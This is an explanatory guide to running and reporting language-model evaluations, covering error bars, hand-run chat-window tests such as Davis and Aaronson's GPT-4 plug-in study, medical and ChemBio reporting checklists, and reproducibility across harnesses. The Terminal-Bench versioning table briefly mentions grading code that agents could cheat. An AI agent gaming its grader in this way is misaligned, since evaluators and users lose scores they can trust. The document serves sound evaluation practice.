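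Epoch's error bars show one standard error on each side of the average, calculated with Miller's method. A reader who takes them for 95% intervals will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are. For a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch measured 55% ± 3 on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Most of the 3-point standard error comes from the choice of items, which can't explain the gap because both used the same test. Random variation in the responses adds at most 0.9 points of standard error to Epoch's average and 3.4 to a single run by Anthropic. Epoch's explanation, a difference in prompts or settings, is therefore more likely.

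Some tests report a single run and use repeats only to check it. *HEPToolBench 1.2* ranks models by one designated run. Repeating ten of the models five times each showed that the ranking can't separate models that differ by only one or two passed tasks. One model passed 9 tasks in its designated run but 10 or 11 in every repeat.

A plus-or-minus sign alone doesn't tell the reader which kind of spread it describes. For the 75% score in the example, after 16 runs, it could stand for any of these:

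| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between single runs | √(W/n) | 1.7 points |
| Standard error for the same items | √(W/(nK)) | 0.4 points |
| Standard error for similar items | √((B + W/K)/n) | 2.6 points |
| 95% interval for similar items | 1.96 × the line above | 5.0 points |

Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets beneath the score, along with the number of items and, if they come in groups, the number of groups. Zhou and colleagues would add the estimates of $B$ and $W$ so that readers can calculate either kind of error. A full entry for the example might read: "75.0%, 198 items, 16 runs at the default temperature; standard error 0.4 points on these items and 2.6 points for similar items."

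## How should a test typed into a chat window be run and recorded?

Someone who tests a model by typing into ChatGPT or claude.ai usually can't report the temperature, the exact model version or the full prompt, because the product sets these without showing them. The results can still be useful, since many people use the chat product. But they reflect the product as well as the model, and the tester has to write down much of what a harness would log automatically.

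### What a chat window adds

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) set out MI-CLEAR-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical tests of language models, in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. They warn that chat products may add hidden instructions to the prompt and carry memory over from earlier chats. Developers can change these features without notice and tailor them to individual users, so two testers who type the same question may in effect send different prompts.

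The model's input also includes everything that came earlier in the same chat. An API request contains no earlier questions unless the tester includes them, so Park and colleagues recommend sending each standalone question through the API separately. They see a better case for the chat window when the task is a conversation, such as a model playing a patient in an interview.

| Feature | How it can change a result | What the tester can do |
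|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | They form part of the prompt | Clear any personal instructions; the developer's own will remain |
| Memory of earlier chats | An answer may draw on a previous test question | Turn memory off, or use a temporary chat |
| Earlier messages in the same chat | One answer can influence the next | Start a new chat for each item |
| Automatic choice of model | Different items may go to different models | Choose a named model if the menu allows it |
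| Search and other tools | The model may find a published answer, or a tool may fail | Turn them off if there is a switch, and otherwise note which ones the model used |
| Message limits | A run may take several days or continue on a smaller model | Note each interruption, and stop if the model changes |
| Regenerate button | It can replace a valid answer with another | Leave it alone once a valid answer has arrived |

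Both ChatGPT and Claude have offered temporary chats and a setting to turn memory off, but ordinary users cannot remove the developer's hidden instructions. The settings vary by product and subscription, so testers should take a screenshot of the settings page on the first day. They can also check whether memory is off by mentioning a made-up detail in one chat and asking about it in the next.

The model name on the screen may not show which version is running. Park and colleagues note that an interface labelled "gpt-4o" could have been running any of three versions, dated May, August and November 2024. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 study of advice to parents about vitamin D, makes the same point about chatbot names in general. The date of each question is often the best clue to which version answered it.

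### Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems

In the summer of 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems in mathematics and science with each of two ChatGPT plug-ins, add-ons that connected the model to outside tools. One plug-in sent questions to Wolfram Alpha, a service that does calculations and looks up facts. The other, Code Interpreter, let the model write and run programs. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) reports the results.

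| Problem set | Problems | Wolfram Alpha: dates | Wolfram Alpha: score | Code Interpreter: dates | Code Interpreter: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 28 June – 9 July | 8.25 | 10–12 July | 10 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 9–10 July | 30.7 | 10–12 July | 34.2 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 27 July – 2 August | 14.3 | 27 July – 2 August | 13.8 |

The test dates matter for the comparison between plug-ins. Davis and Aaronson had nearly finished testing Wolfram Alpha on the first two sets when they learned that Code Interpreter existed, so they tested Code Interpreter afterwards. If OpenAI had changed GPT-4 in between, the change would have looked like a difference between the plug-ins. A change of this kind is less likely to have affected the results on the third set, because they tested both plug-ins on it in the same week.

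The testers started a new chat for every problem except for 12 questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order on a map. For those, they explained the idea once and then sent messages such as "How about New Orleans, Louisiana; Springfield, Illinois; Jacksonville, Florida". GPT-4 got five of the 12 right with Wolfram Alpha and nine with Code Interpreter, while guessing would get six on average. Because the questions shared a chat, one misunderstanding could have affected all of them. The opening question, as printed in the paper, asks whether the cities are in "counterclockwise or counterclockwise order". If the model received that wording, the mistake remained in the chat for all 12 questions.

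Davis and Aaronson reworded some problems during testing and ran them again. One had left out a unit of length, and another was ambiguous about the position of a cube. They say they made these changes because the problems were faulty, not because of the results. That is the right reason to reword a problem, but a tester may notice an ambiguity only after reading an unexpected answer. Keeping both wordings and both responses lets readers judge whether the change was justified.

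They also deleted a problem after running it, because they discovered that nobody knew the correct answer. The problem was to find the largest set of 100-bit strings in which every two differ in at least 40 places. The deletion was reasonable because no response could have been graded.

Their results tables mark seven of the 210 attempts as having no answer. Six scored zero. The seventh scored 0.75 because Wolfram Alpha had returned the right distance in metres, but GPT-4 could not get it converted to astronomical units after eight calls to the plug-in. In one of the six that scored zero, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped without answering, although it could give the date without the plug-in.

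These notes on what caused the failures help justify the scores. The failures arose between the model and its tool, and the test was of the two together, so scoring them zero is fairer than it would be for a website outage. Excluding Wolfram Alpha's two unanswered problems would raise its score on the calculation-free set from 57.9% to 60.1%.

### When an API is not a substitute

Davis and Aaronson contrast their method with SciBench's, a larger test from the same summer. SciBench connected GPT models to Wolfram's software through its own prompts instead of the official plug-in, and found that this lowered performance. Davis and Aaronson concluded that the official plug-in improved performance, though they had run few tests of GPT-4 without plug-ins. The evidence is limited, partly because the two tests used different problems. Still, an evaluator who rebuilds a chat product through the API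 may get different results than the product would give.

Some recent medical studies make clear that they are testing the product. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* compares five chatbot websites, each with its recorded settings, on questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* limits its findings to what the public websites produced during the query period.

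That choice makes sense if the question is what advice a patient would have received, but the hidden features can still affect the results. If a tester's account has stored that they work in medicine, the answers may differ from those a patient would get, so even a product test needs a fresh account or one with memory turned off.

### Why nobody can repeat the 2023 test

OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) notes that GPT-4 apparently had Code Interpreter's abilities built in by then, but that he knew of no way for it to still use Wolfram Alpha. Half of the original test had therefore become impossible to run within a year, even for someone with the exact problems, dates and prompts.

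Davis instead gave the same collection to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, in September 2024. It got 24 of the 32 arbitrary numerical problems right, 48 of the 53 calculation-free problems and 18 of the 20 motivated numerical problems. The improvement over 2023 is far too large for random variation to explain, but the follow-up does not show whether the 2023 scores were repeatable, because it tested a different product.

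The conditions had changed in smaller ways too. Davis corrected a test problem that had used the chemical symbol for potassium instead of the one for phosphorus. The problems and answers had been online for a year, so they might have been in o1-preview's training data, though Davis doubts that this had much effect.

Davis's score also includes answers the model never gave. He tried only three of the 12 questions about clockwise order, saw that o1-preview had found a method that worked, and counted all 12 as correct. If the other nine count as missing, the calculation-free score could be from 39 to 48 out of 53. Because the method worked, the top of that range is much more likely. But readers can tell observed answers from assumed ones only because Davis disclosed the shortcut.

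The arbitrary numerical score is also somewhat uncertain. The list of wrong answers includes eight problems, but Davis's discussion describes errors in the answers to two others, one about a pendulum and one about bank accounts. He may have accepted those answers as close enough. Marking both wrong would lower the score from 24 to 22, but a reader would need the responses and the grading rule to decide whether to do so.

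### What the medical guidelines require

MI-CLEAR-LLM requires testers to report the date of each query to a commercial model, how they accessed the model, and any hidden instructions or memory they know about. Testers using a chat window must also report whether they entered the questions all at once or one after another.

For repeated questions, the checklist covers the number of attempts, settings such as temperature, the consistency of the responses, and the tester's rule for turning several responses into one result, with the reason for choosing it. Park and colleagues' examples from published studies show how much these rules vary. In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT each question in three separate sessions. They used the first session for the main result and the others to measure consistency. In another, researchers asked for three possible diagnoses, repeated the question five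 times at each of three temperatures, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared in any of the five responses. The model could therefore offer up to 15 diagnoses per case at each temperature.

The other main guideline is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, which covers studies of health advice from chatbots. The CHART Collaborative (2025) developed it with votes from 531 people and discussions among a panel of 48, and presented it in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. It has 12 items divided into 39 parts, including the day, city and country of the queries, whether each prompt had its own chat, and the full text of every response. Location matters because the available models and the correct medical advice can differ between countries. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, for example, states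 that its queries came from China on 1 July 2026.

CHART also provides a flow diagram for recording the numbers of valid responses, missing or invalid responses, repeated queries and discrepancies between repeats. A completed diagram shows whether any answers were lost, but does not separate the losses by cause. CHART leaves researchers to decide how to score missing answers.

*Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), a detailed guide to the checklist, recommends planning for noncommittal answers. A chatbot may refuse a medical question, for example, or list several options without choosing one. Testers can send a follow-up message if they use the same follow-ups for every model. A follow-up is much like a harness's repair request, so the log should also keep the first response and its grade.

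The guide's sample wording also shows how easily a report can claim too much. Its invented study uses the ChatGPT website but gives the model as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" with a temperature of 0.8. According to Park and colleagues, chat websites give users little or no control over temperature, and the label on the screen doesn't reveal the exact version. An honest entry would give the name displayed, the date, and "temperature not adjustable". (The guide does warn that its examples illustrate the checklist and are not models of good method.)

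### How often papers comply

Two reviews have checked published medical studies against these requirements. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 papers from leading journals, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 papers on radiology.

| Detail reported | Leading journals, to June 2024 | Radiology, to December 2024 |
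|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Full wording of prompts | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Separate or shared chats | 34.0% | – |
| Number of attempts | 15.7% | 22.8% |

The wide gap in the first row probably reflects different standards. Suh and colleagues required the exact model version, while Ko and colleagues may have accepted a name such as "GPT-4". The two reviews agree much more closely in the other rows, and most papers in both didn't report the number of attempts. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a score comes from the first response or the best of several.

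Of the 51 radiology papers that reported repeating their queries, 42 explained how they combined the results and 28 analysed how consistent the responses were.

Suh and colleagues found no improvement in papers published after 25 July 2024, when another reporting guideline for medical language models came out. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is only weak evidence that checklists don't work, because MI-CLEAR-LLM came out in September 2024 and the review stopped at the end of that year. Most of the later papers must have been under way before the checklist appeared. Chong Hyun Suh helped write both reviews and the checklist.

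CHART's developers found similar gaps in 137 earlier studies of chatbot health advice. Fewer than 40% of those studies reported details such as the date or the number of chats. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) have since published another checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, with an online version meant to make it easier to use.

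### Running the test by hand

The tester should finalize the wording of every prompt before the test starts and paste each prompt from a file instead of retyping it. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which changing "Calculate" to "Determine" in an instruction substantially changed the responses. Trying the prompts first on questions outside the test avoids most of the mid-test rewording that Davis and Aaronson had to do.

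If the test compares several products, the tester should alternate between them or choose the order at random. Otherwise, an update or outage during the test may affect only one of them. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a 2026 study of advice on bacterial vaginosis, recommends that future studies synchronise or randomise their queries. It put 61 questions to five chatbots within five days, and acknowledges that its results do not show that the rankings are stable or the performance repeatable.

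Repeating each question would help, but doing so by hand takes a lot of time. Asking each chatbot each of those questions once produces 305 responses, and asking five times produces 1,525. If each response takes two minutes to enter and save, 1,525 would take about 51 hours. A tester who does not have that much time can repeat a random sample of the questions, chosen before seeing any answers, to roughly estimate how much the responses vary.

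When a response does not appear in full, the tester should save any partial text and reload the page, because the server may have finished the response after the connection broke. If the response is still incomplete, the tester can paste the prompt into a new chat and record the new attempt as a retry. Pressing "regenerate" after a complete answer is a rerun, so if the tester does this by accident, the first answer should still count.

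A spreadsheet with one row for every try, including failed ones, is enough to record all this. An invented log might contain these rows:

| Item | Try | Time | What appeared | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 November, 14:02 | Complete answer | Saved and graded it |
| 13 | 1 | 3 November, 14:05 | Two sentences, then an error message | Saved the text, reloaded, resent in a new chat |
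| 13 | 2 | 3 November, 14:08 | Complete answer | Saved and graded it |
| 14 | 1 | 3 November, 14:11 | Refusal | Saved it and recorded a refusal |
| 15 | 1 | 3 November, 14:13 | Notice that the message limit had been reached | Stopped until the next day |
| 15 | 2 | 4 November, 09:00 | Complete answer | Saved and graded it |

The log records that two of the four items needed a second try and that the answers came from two different days. If the tester had kept only the final answers, readers could not tell that anything had gone wrong with items 13 and 15.

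### What any report should record

Most of these details matter for API tests too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for developers' own tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The table below compares its summary checklist with the two medical guidelines.

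| Detail | MI-CLEAR-LLM | CHART | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes, with the date of release or update | Yes, including whether it matches the released model |
| Provider or access route | Yes | Yes | No separate item |
| Dates of the test | Yes, for commercial models | Yes, with the location | No separate item |
| Settings | Yes | For tuned or new models | As part of the description of how the test drew out the model's abilities |
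| Number of runs or attempts | Yes | Repeated queries | Yes, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Missing answers | No separate item | Total only | No separate item |
| Retries | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Raw responses | No separate item | Yes, all of them | One example |

None of the three has an item for retries or requires a breakdown of losses by cause. One sentence can report both: "Of 500 attempts, 488 produced an answer, nine of them after a retry; five ended in refusals, four in truncated responses, and three in server errors that persisted after three tries." With those numbers and the raw responses, a reader can recalculate the score under a different rule.

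STREAM requires evaluators to state which safety measures were active. This is useful because filters can cause refusals, and a general evaluator might overlook it. Publishing every response is harder in STREAM's field, because some could help an attacker. STREAM recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing a statement from that body in the report.

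Developers often left out such information before the standard existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the test it documented best, OpenAI's report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. No report gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

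The missing details can hide real differences. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the test's name would have found conflicting results on whether o3 was better.

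The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted guidance on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. The draft does not cover tests typed by hand, but their method needs to be visible to others too.

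### Reproducing a score from a commercial model

Epoch AI regularly tries to match scores that developers have published, and its experience shows why the record needs so many details. Four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond all word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Even so, Epoch reports that developers' scores on that test generally match independent results. An exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch's and Anthropic's scores differed by ten points.

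Tests of agents are harder to reproduce. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The choice of API can also change the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions format. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own API format and the standard one. The report should therefore name the provider, the API and the harness version, because "tested through the API" is too vague.

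### Rerun, regrade or reuse

A test's questions and grading rules may also change after the evaluator has collected results. Terminal-Bench's three-part version numbers show what should happen to old results.

| Part of the version number that goes up | Examples of what changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Tasks, prompts, tools, or the agent's time and memory | Rerun |
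| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Grading code that was too strict or that agents could cheat | Regrade |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, or a fix to an unreliable reference solution | Reuse |

The update after version 3.0 became 4.0 instead of 3.1 because it changed both the set of tasks and the resources available to agents. If the only change is that a task is removed, an evaluator with a complete log can recalculate the score without new attempts at the other tasks. But the agents might have behaved differently with more time and memory, so the old attempts were no longer comparable.

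The same rule works for a small test in a chat window. When Davis and Aaronson added a missing unit to a problem, they had to rerun it, because the model had answered a different question. Correcting only an answer key would require regrading, and fixing a typing error in the paper's description would require neither. In September 2024 they noticed that two of their problems were still misworded and that they had miscalculated one of the answers. They could no longer rerun the Wolfram Alpha half of the test, but they had kept the responses. They checked these and found that the model's errors on both problems were too serious for the wording to explain, so they did not change the scores.
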